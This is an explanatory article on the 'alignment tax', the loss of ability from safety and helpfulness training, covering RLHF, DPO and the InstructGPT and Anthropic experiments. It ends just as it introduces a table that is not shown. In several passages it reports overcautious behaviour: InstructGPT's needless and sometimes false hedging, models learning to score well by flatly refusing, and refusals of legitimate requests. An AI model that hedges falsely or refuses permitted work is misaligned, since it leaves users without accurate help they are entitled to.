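# The alignment tax: what safety and helpfulness training costs in ability, and what agreeable answers cost in accuracy

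## What is an alignment tax, and where does the term come from?

An alignment tax is what developers give up to make an AI system behave as people want, compared with building a similar system without that work. The work can take extra money, computing power or researchers' time, or delay the system by months. It can also make the system worse at some tasks. People who study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly use the phrase for this loss of ability, which they usually measure as a drop in test scores. Some of them call it a "safety tax".

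If the alignment tax were zero, nobody would have a performance reason to prefer the unaligned system. At the other extreme, alignment would destroy all of the system's usefulness, and developers would have to deploy it unaligned or go without. Most real cases fall between these extremes, but in a few the tax is negative, meaning that alignment training improves the system's scores.

### How developers align a language model

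Developers first train a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The resulting base model continues text, which is a different skill from answering people. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort, because either could plausibly come next on a web page.

OpenAI's answer to this was InstructGPT, a version of its base model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe three training steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is further training on examples of the wanted answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write such examples, and this step used about 13,000 prompts. In the second step, the contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the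 researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how well people would like the answer.

The third step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step needs no new human labels. Ouyang and colleagues describe the resulting model as aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and do not claim to have captured human values in general.

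A reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and enough training against it will turn up strange answers that it overrates. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt x and an answer y, training then pushes up the average of

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

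Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference model (usually the one that came out of SFT), and β sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model in training now gives it 1 in 10. The ratio is 100, its natural logarithm is about 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.46 off the reward.

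Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. It works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimizes

−log σ( β · { log [ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − log [ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] } )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, training widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, measured from where the reference model started.

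Researchers use benchmarks to find out whether any of this has reduced the model's ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school mathematics word problems, and in HumanEval the model writes short Python functions that must pass tests.

### From development time to test scores

The idea is older than these methods and was originally about development time rather than benchmarks. In February 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, published *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* on the explanatory website Arbital. The page compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but keeping its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence.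 Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or at least two years longer, whichever is less. That means at least one extra year if the other project takes two years, and at least two extra years if it takes ten.

Yudkowsky supports this with engineering experience, pointing to NASA, which wrote almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and to the difference between an amateur's encryption scheme and a really secure channel. Yudkowsky also lists extra work that a careful AI project would take on: building tools to inspect the system, routing major decisions through a human, and stopping to investigate surprises instead of patching them. Alignment could therefore be easy in theory and still add 50% to a project's length in practice, though the page does not use the word "tax". None of this is measurement, and the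 50% figure is a judgement about a kind of project that nobody had run.

That word came from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the first recorded use to his talk on August 29, 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and notes that Christiano attributed the idea to Yudkowsky. In the talk, Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", meaning the gap between an AI that is robustly trying to do what its user wants and one that is simply as competent as possible. Christiano posted the talk and its slides that October in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). In a comment on the post, another researcher, Rohin Shah, described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety" and pointed out that Christiano's diagram applies it only to alignment. The tax doesn't include the general work of making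 AI competent, because developers would do that work anyway.

Christiano also distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it, and *alignment tax*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, still uses that distinction. Getting the tax paid means persuading individual companies or governments to bear the extra cost, or arranging agreements so that a whole group bears it together and nobody gains by defecting. Reducing the tax is a job for technical research. Researchers might advance kinds of AI that are easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs a person can read and check, or they might find ways to align the methods everyone already uses, including opaque neural networks, at little cost. Nearly all the experiments on language models take this last approach.

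Discussion of the alignment tax extended to language models in December 2021 with *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). In a section headed "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", the paper described a general worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. Askell and colleagues used a mild method of alignment, placing 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each request. They ran the same tests with and without those conversations. The largest models did better on Python tasks with the prompt, an example of an alignment bonus. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might still weaken models.

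The InstructGPT paper came three months later. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on several public benchmarks during RLHF and called this "an example of an 'alignment tax'", putting the term in quotation marks as writers do with a phrase already in use. Christiano's talk is two and a half years older, so neither the InstructGPT paper nor any later one coined the term. Crediting the InstructGPT paper would be an understandable mistake, though, because Christiano co-wrote it.

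Yudkowsky was thinking of the months or years that alignment would add to a project at the edge of superintelligence. By 2022, the same idea was being measured in points lost on reading comprehension and translation benchmarks. A small loss on a benchmark is good news about a model's performance, but it is very little evidence of how much time alignment would add to such a project.

### Three kinds of tax, and a way to price one of them

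Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, described three kinds of alignment tax in a blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss on some capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who supply feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release.

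Leike estimates that developing InstructGPT probably cost between 5% and 20% of what developing GPT-3 did. Most of that effort does not depend on the size of the model, so the share should shrink as models grow, though Leike expects developers to spend more on alignment for larger models anyway. The alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3 and later took about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike doubts this trend will continue, because the existing pipeline will not be enough once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, and the methods to replace it were still under development.

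Leike proposes measuring the performance tax as extra computing at inference time, when a trained model produces an answer, because a company can't tell from a four-point drop on a benchmark what the drop will cost. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model needs T% more inference computing to reach Z, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computing is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 to catch up uses twice the computing, so its tax is 100%.

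In Leike's other example, a model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, and he gives the tax as 40%. By the definition it should be 30%. Out of a hundred tasks, ninety take one unit each and ten take four each, for a total of 130 units, while the unaligned model would use 100.

The measure has the advantage of using a unit that companies already track. But it assumes that extra attempts can restore the old score and that there is a way to pick the best attempt. If training has removed a skill entirely, no finite T is enough. Most published studies simply report the drop in score.

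### Score before, minus score after

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write that drop down as a formula. In plain notation:

tax = Φ(model before alignment; D) − Φ(model after alignment; D)

D is a fixed evaluation set, such as a group of benchmarks, and Φ is the score on it. A positive result is a loss and a negative one is a bonus. The formula doesn't specify which model counts as "before" or what goes into D, and either choice can change the result a lot.

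Take the first. Sun and colleagues define "before" as the pretrained model, but run their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, two models that their makers had already trained to follow instructions. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from the Llama model. In one experiment there, further training for helpfulness on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preference judgements, had these effects:

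| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice knowledge | 68.78 | 66.22 | 2.56 |
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 80.55 | 70.68 | 9.87 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 83.62 | 81.57 | 2.05 |
| HumanEval | writing Python functions | 66.46 | 62.80 | 3.66 |
| GSM8K | mathematics word problems | 84.91 | 76.27 | 8.64 |
| Average | | 76.86 | 71.51 | 5.35 |

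Over the same training, the model's alignment score rose 3.76 points, from 61.64 to 65.40, while its general ability fell 5.35 points, though the two scales may not be directly comparable. The 5.35-point loss covers only a second round of alignment and leaves out whatever ability the model lost or gained in the first. The choice of starting point matters for IFEval, which tests instruction following and shows the largest loss in the table. A base model has had no training in following instructions and would probably do badly on that test, so the same final model might well show a gain if it were compared with the base model.

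Other studies start from the base model. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) uses the term for a loss of variety in a model's answers rather than a lower test score. Liu had models answer each question ten times and measured the share of questions on which all ten answers were effectively the same. That share was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. In another model family, it was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. The tax in that family is therefore 4.0 percentage points if it covers alignment as a whole, but 2.5 if it covers only preference training (DPO). Both measures are sensible, but comparing one with the other is misleading.

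The measured tax depends just as much on which tasks are tested. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tested a model on three narrow tasks after training with a variant of DPO. The score fell by 30.16 points on a routing task, by 3.52 on producing JSON (a structured data format), and by 0.55 on extracting information, which was too little to detect. A team that tested only extraction would have reported no tax. The average loss was about 11 points, which is not close to the result on any of the three tasks.

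Some recent work uses the term "alignment tax" without any subtraction. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, uses it for a tendency of flattery and poor truthfulness ratings to occur in the same answers.

### Why the size of the tax matters

Researchers care about the size of the alignment tax because it may affect whether people adopt aligned models. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a procedure without a tax because, they argued, a tax gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but unaligned. Leike imagines several companies with equally capable pretrained models, one of which aligns its model more thoroughly and loses some performance on a capability its customers need. Those customers can move to a competitor, and switching is easy if they reach the model through an API (a programming interface). Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might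 be prohibitive in such a market, unless a universal standard imposed it on every company. Even a company without competitors has a reason to avoid the tax, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and each month of delay means lost revenue.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when its alignment tax is low, and it counts both lost capability and difficulty of implementation as part of that tax. Its method adds synthetic text to the pretraining data, which the paper presents as an advantage because it needs no new algorithm.

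There is little hard evidence that alignment taxes have driven customers away. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with tighter safety restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. Leike concedes that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. The largest case is evidence of the opposite effect. Base models are awkward to use, and Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, regardless of benchmark results, so for them the overall tax was negative. The adoption argument therefore applies most to the parts of alignment that customers may experience as a pure loss, such as refusals of legitimate requests, and much less to training that makes a model helpful.

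Leike also argues that a heavy performance tax would be tolerable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they have no customers to lose. If the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget before tax, a tax of 1,000% raises it to 11%, which a developer could still afford. This holds only if the new model's tax is not much heavier than the old one's, since otherwise the costs compound with each generation. Delay would be harder to tolerate, even for these systems, because capabilities would keep advancing while the alignment work caught up.

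## What did the InstructGPT experiment lose, and what did it gain?

Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020, at three sizes of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). At each size they trained three aligned models. The first had only SFT. The second, which they called PPO, also went through reinforcement learning. The third, PPO-ptx, went through the same reinforcement learning with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. They named this last model InstructGPT.

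All the prompts in the reinforcement learning step came from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted help with writing. The contractors sorted customer prompts by type and found that about 57% asked for open-ended text or brainstorming, while about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions. Public benchmarks more often test classification and question answering, because a computer can easily mark the results. Most of the benchmarks in the experiment therefore tested skills that the training had barely covered.

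### The losses

Four benchmarks show the pattern well. In SQuADv2, the model answers questions about a paragraph, or replies "Not in background" if the answer isn't there. DROP also uses passages, but its questions require some counting or comparing. Both use the F1 score, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the expected one. In the translation test, the model translates 1,500 French sentences into English, and the BLEU score measures overlap with a reference translation. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description, and the score is the percentage of correct choices.

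The table gives few-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. "Few-shot" means the prompt contains worked examples before the real question, and "zero-shot" means it contains none. The tax columns use GPT-3 as the starting point.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Tax with PPO | Tax with PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 17.80 | −0.18 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 7.49 | 1.93 |
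| French to English | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 13.35 | 3.17 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 3.2 | −2.9 |

Reinforcement learning without pretraining text mixed in lowered all four scores, with very large losses on SQuADv2 and translation. On both, the 175-billion-parameter PPO model did worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored 58.86 and 31.37 respectively.

The largest model lost the most on all four benchmarks. On SQuADv2, PPO lowered scores by 10.75 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 9.99 at 6 billion and 17.80 at 175 billion. Size may not be the cause, because Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout and could try only two learning rates (settings for how big each training step is) on the largest model.

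Scores on some tasks didn't fall. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the largest GPT-3 scored 61.4% with examples, PPO 71.1% and PPO-ptx 76.5%. On a test of whether a piece of a film review is positive or negative, GPT-3 and PPO both scored 94.4%.

Nor did all the damage come from reinforcement learning. The DROP scores of the 175-billion-parameter models look quite different without worked examples:

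| DROP | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| Few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |

SFT alone cut the zero-shot score from 27.53 to 15.79. But with four worked passages in the prompt, the same model scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3. It could evidently still do the reasoning, so the zero-shot loss is probably due largely to the form of its answers. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that answered "People aged 25 to 44 were second most numerous" would be correct, but its F1 score would be 50 out of 100 because only three of its nine words match. A low score can therefore mean that answers are wrong or just wordy. Worked examples help separate the two by showing the model how short an answer should be.

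The PPO model's few-shot losses are harder to explain this way, because it was given the same worked examples and still fell 7.49 points short on DROP and 17.80 on SQuADv2. Subtracting the SFT scores doesn't give the exact share due to reinforcement learning, because the PPO models started from a gentler version of SFT, with two passes through the contractors' examples instead of 16, and with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

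Ordinary SFT still causes an alignment tax in newer models. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe losses on tasks outside the training data, including GSM8K and MMLU, and proposed a modified method that reduces them.

### Mixing the old training text back in

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by adding a term to the training objective. PPO-ptx training pushes up this quantity:

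average of { r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ] } + γ · average of log π(z)

The first average is the ordinary RLHF objective, taken over customer prompts x and the model's answers y. Its reference model, π_SFT, is the fine-tuned model that training started from. Ouyang and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to 0.02.

The second average is new. In it, z is a piece of text drawn from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log π(z) is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that text. Training the model to increase this value continues its pretraining on next-token prediction while it learns to earn higher scores from the reward model. The pretraining coefficient γ sets the weight of this term, and was 27.8 for PPO-ptx and zero for PPO. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes the added term as a way to keep a model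 close to a chosen dataset.

A stronger KL penalty would have been a simpler remedy. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by setting γ to zero, using the original GPT-3 as the reference model, and raising β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times the default. Making an answer a hundred times more likely lowers the reward by about 0.09 at the default and about 9.2 at 2.0. Even at 2.0, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts fell a long way. In a separate test that kept the pretraining text, human raters scored models highest when β was around 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly when it was 0 or 2.

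The likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the model's own answers to customer prompts. It mostly limits changes in how the model writes stories or suggests ideas, which are the same changes that earn reward. It only indirectly affects how the model translates French or reads a passage full of statistics, because customers seldom asked for such things. The pretraining term acts directly on a far wider range of text and leaves the model free to answer customers in a new way. Ouyang and colleagues also concluded that the pretraining data was critical, but their tests didn't isolate why it worked.

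Ouyang and colleagues then varied γ on the same small model, and values of 20 or more restored performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. Higher values lowered the reward somewhat, but the contractors' ratings hardly depended on the exact value, and 27.8 seemed to work at every model size. Because they tested the remedy on these two benchmarks, the recovery there is partly a result of tuning. Translation is a fairer test, and the mix cut the few-shot loss there by about three quarters, from 13.35 points to 3.17.

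The repair was incomplete in other ways. The zero-shot DROP score stayed at 15.23, more than 12 points below GPT-3's, and the zero-shot SQuADv2 score was 59.85 against GPT-3's 64.30. People who use a chatbot rarely supply worked examples, so these zero-shot losses may be closer to what they would experience. The benefit also faded when Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long. Its scores on both benchmarks started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

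Ouyang and colleagues mixed in eight pretraining examples for every answer in the reinforcement learning step, about two million in all, which doubled the training time. With four examples per answer, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. With 32, early runs earned better human ratings but took several times as long.

In Leike's terms, the remedy turned part of a performance tax into a development tax. OpenAI did the extra computing once, during training, and customers didn't have to wait longer for each answer. Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to one day of work by a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the whole run added about 1.6%. The pretraining mix would account for roughly half of that if computing rose in line with training time. These figures leave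 out experiments, staff and contractors, which helps explain why Leike's estimate of 5% to 20% for the whole project is so much higher.

### The gains

People strongly preferred the aligned models. The contractors chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Adding pretraining text, which repaired the benchmark scores, made little difference to these preferences.

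Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. On customer prompts, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Training on tasks that resemble benchmarks was clearly a poor way to please OpenAI's customers, and a drop in scores on such tasks is an equally poor guide to whether those customers would notice a loss of ability.

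InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time versus 41%) in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but had no advantage without that request, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for offensive text. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

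InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's API in January 2022. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the deployed versions used the same human feedback but a slightly different training method, so the research paper's scores do not exactly match those of the deployed models.

### Truthfulness, and what the remedy did to it

The largest measured gain was on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that can lead people, and models trained on their writing, to repeat popular falsehoods. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes, and a model could get a perfect score by never answering. They therefore also measure how many answers are both truthful and informative. A human participant scored 87% on that stricter measure.

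These are the percentages of truthful and informative answers in the InstructGPT experiment, with a standard question-and-answer prompt:

| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion | 18.6 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

In the largest model, reinforcement learning tripled the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, from 25.1% to 75.2%. SFT alone raised it only to 27.1%. SFT made many more answers truthful (51.5%, up from 28.4%), but few of the additional truthful answers were informative.

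Adding the pretraining mix then reversed some of this gain. The largest model fell back to 68.9%, losing about an eighth of its improvement, while the smallest lost more than 70% of its own. Lin and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate web text will repeat false claims that are common there. This may explain the drop, because the pretraining mix trains the model on more of that text. Ouyang and colleagues warn in general terms that the mix may bring back unwanted behaviour from the pretraining data. The mix therefore seems to have made the models less truthful even as it restored performance on reading comprehension and translation benchmarks, and an alignment tax measured only on those benchmarks would leave out this loss.

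These percentages come from an automatic judge, and they are too high for InstructGPT. The judge was a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues had trained on human verdicts, and on earlier models it usually agreed with people 90% to 96% of the time. They had already noticed that it was less reliable on long answers, which InstructGPT nearly always writes, and tended to label them informative. In a February 2022 blog post, Evans, Lin and Hilton reported that people who evaluated a random sample gave InstructGPT lower scores than the judge had. They suggested that the judge had learned to associate hedging with truthfulness, and that long answers usually mention something relevant without necessarily asserting it.

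Ouyang and colleagues also report human evaluations, in which InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while the automatic scores imply nearly three times as often. The smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, which fits the large loss in the table.

The choice of questions could also have favoured InstructGPT. Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the 817 questions after discarding any candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But on the other 380, the PPO models still had a significant lead, only a couple of percentage points smaller.

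### False premises and hedging

Ouyang and colleagues also describe simple mistakes they noticed while using the largest InstructGPT. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but many theories, and that some experts believed eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of these theories, but never pointed out that people don't eat socks. GPT-3 did no better, answering that eating socks lets a person taste "the essence of enlightenment". The example therefore shows that InstructGPT still accepted a false premise, now in the tone of a cautious expert, but not that alignment made the model worse at handling false premises.

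Ouyang and colleagues' explanation is that few training prompts contained false premises, so the model had little chance to learn how to handle them. The instructions to the contractors may also have contributed. For the final evaluations, the contractors were asked to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and told that a good answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should reject the premise. But helpfulness to the user came first when they labelled the training data, so they may have had less reason to mark down an answer that accepted a false premise.

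InstructGPT also hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball and the distance to the pumpkin. It eventually mentioned the obvious answer, that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions caused the hedging. They had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and the contractors may have come to favour hedged answers in general. The reward model would then have learned that preference.

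This kind of hedging can be false. Evans and colleagues point out that InstructGPT often called a question hard to answer because the answer depended on several factors, when those factors didn't make it hard. Ouyang and colleagues expected that both the hedging and the trouble with false premises would shrink dramatically if people wrote prompts to make the model fail and OpenAI trained on the results.

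## Do larger models lose less when they are aligned?

Larger models usually lose less on standard benchmarks when developers align them, and some score higher afterwards. But part of that gain comes from easier access to abilities the base model already had. Researchers have also recently found substantial losses in large models.

InstructGPT gave little reason to expect larger models to lose less, since its largest version lost the most when OpenAI left out the pretraining text. Support for this idea comes mainly from two papers by Anthropic.

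### The alignment bonus

In the early prompting experiment by Askell and colleagues, sample conversations helped the largest models (13 billion and 52 billion parameters) with Python tasks but made small ones considerably worse, apparently because the small models handled a 4,600-word prompt poorly. On Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the conversations lowered scores slightly, and the loss didn't clearly depend on model size. Changing the test's format affected scores far more.

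Askell and colleagues also trained models to behave as if the conversations were always there, a method they called context distillation. It minimizes

D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p(X) )

where C is the fixed set of conversations, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. This KL divergence reaches zero when the new model, without the conversations, gives every text the probability that the original gives it with them. The cost on Lambada was again small.

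*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested RLHF on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Scores were averaged over seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, school science, trivia, common sense and predicting how passages end. RLHF lowered the average in small models. At 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, it left few-shot scores about level and raised zero-shot scores, an improvement Bai and colleagues called an "alignment bonus". TriviaQA was the only benchmark on which these large models did not beat their base versions.

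Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters, but this is a rough figure because they had no model between about 3 billion and 13 billion. Their set-up may have exaggerated the trend. They acknowledge that the human feedback may have suited large models better, because they collected it with 52-billion-parameter models. They also listed the answer options in multiple-choice questions, which tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores.

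Size can't be the whole explanation. On HellaSwag, Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model scored higher after alignment training, while OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter PPO model scored lower. Neither had pretraining text mixed into its reinforcement learning, but the methods differed in other ways. Anthropic skipped the supervised fine-tuning stage and used reward models of up to 52 billion parameters, while OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion.

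### Coding, summarization and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues also checked whether alignment would interfere with a specialized skill. They took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF training, which contained hardly any code. On HumanEval, small models got worse and large ones improved. The largest model stayed ahead of its base version even when Bai and colleagues gave both up to 100 attempts per task and chose the best sampling settings for each. But the gains were modest, and putting a couple of code examples in the base model's prompt worked slightly better. When the prompt contained buggy code, RLHF gave no advantage.

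In the summarization experiment, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of summaries, comparisons of assistant conversations, or both. Large reward models trained on both judged each kind as well as the specialized ones did. This is good evidence that one model can learn both kinds of judgement, but the experiment didn't test whether an aligned model writes worse summaries.

Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to combine. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at identifying the more helpful answer. Larger models combined the two better. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter reward model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one.

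Some of this conflict came from how they collected the data. In conversations meant to provoke harmful answers, the crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two answers, so the models learned what to avoid but saw few examples of very good replies to harmful requests. The models could easily score well by flatly refusing.

### GPT-4's exam scores

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average barely moved, but individual exams moved in both directions:

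| Exam | Base model | After RLHF | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7 | 63.3 | −11.6 |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 | −10.0 |
| LSAT | 67.0 | 72.0 | −5.0 |
| SAT mathematics | 91.4 | 86.2 | 5.2 |
| AP Art History | 72.5 | 66.2 | 6.3 |
| SAT writing | 90.9 | 84.1 | 6.8 |
| Average of all exams | 73.7 | 74.0 | −0.3 |

Some of these differences are probably noise. The largest gain in the table, on the 60-question chemistry exam, amounts to seven more correct answers.

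Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, found that the base model scored roughly 3% to 5% higher than the released GPT-4 on medical questions. Their method steered models towards the letters of the available options, so badly formatted answers are unlikely to explain the gap. One model can't show a trend with size, but the result suggests that alignment can leave a large model's average score unchanged and still lower its score in a particular field.

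### New ability or easier access?

A base model may fail a zero-shot question that it could have answered, because its reply isn't in a usable form. Suppose a model can answer 70 out of 100 questions but gives a usable reply only 60% of the time, so it scores about 42. If alignment makes every reply usable but also makes the model unable to answer five of those 70 questions, its score rises to 65. The benchmark would then show a gain of about 23 points even though the model can answer fewer questions than before.

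Few-shot prompts reduce this problem by showing the wanted format. Bai and colleagues found their bonus in zero-shot tests but no comparable gain in few-shot ones, as we would expect if alignment training made existing abilities easier to access. The success of a simple prompt on the coding test also suggests this. But the training did not make those abilities fully accessible. Bai and colleagues argue that a model that really followed instructions would do as well zero-shot as an unaligned model does few-shot, and their models were "very far" from that.

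*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared what six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, represent internally with how they answer. It used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. One task was to judge whether statements were true, including statements containing a negation. The probes were perfect or nearly perfect on every model, but several base models answered badly. Post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining, corrected those answers by getting the models to use information they already represented.

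When the task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training instead made the models' answers worse on average, lowering their sensitivity (a measure on which zero means chance) by 0.34. Probes again separated the two kinds of text well. So a change in score, whether up or down, doesn't prove that a model has gained or lost the underlying information.

Post-training can seem to add a lot of ability when a comparison ignores how well the test draws out what the base model can already do. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary analysis, human markers gave two base models 2.5% and 2.7%, far below their post-trained versions, but the prompts and answer-length limits also differed between the base and post-trained models. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tuned models equalled or beat their base versions overall in every family.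 On a number of tasks the score rose from zero, which may well mean that the base model gave no usable answer.

### Comparisons since 2025

Recent studies mostly compare a published base model with its finished version. The finished model has often been trained in mathematics and coding as well as aligned, so the difference in ability is the net effect of all this training.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models question by question, because an unchanged average can hide equal numbers of gains and losses. They counted questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, then subtracted the share that lucky guesses would explain:

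forgetting by chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Here a is accuracy and k is the number of options. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 2%, so a raw forgetting rate of 10% becomes 8%. (The paper's own version of this example says about 6%.)

Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few examples only to teach them the answer format. Measured this way, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, and sizeable gains in mathematics. Larger models forgot less, which supports the trend Bai and colleagues saw. Harmon and colleagues report both that gains rise with size and that they fall, so it is unclear whether larger models also gained more. They think the gains mostly reflect better access to what the models had already learned.

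Model size was a poor guide to how much accuracy models lost after tuning in a test of factual recall. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked models for the areas of 100 places, sampled each answer 8 to 12 times and used the most common one. They also gave the tuned models the same unfinished sentences as the base models, to rule out the chat format as the cause of any loss. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

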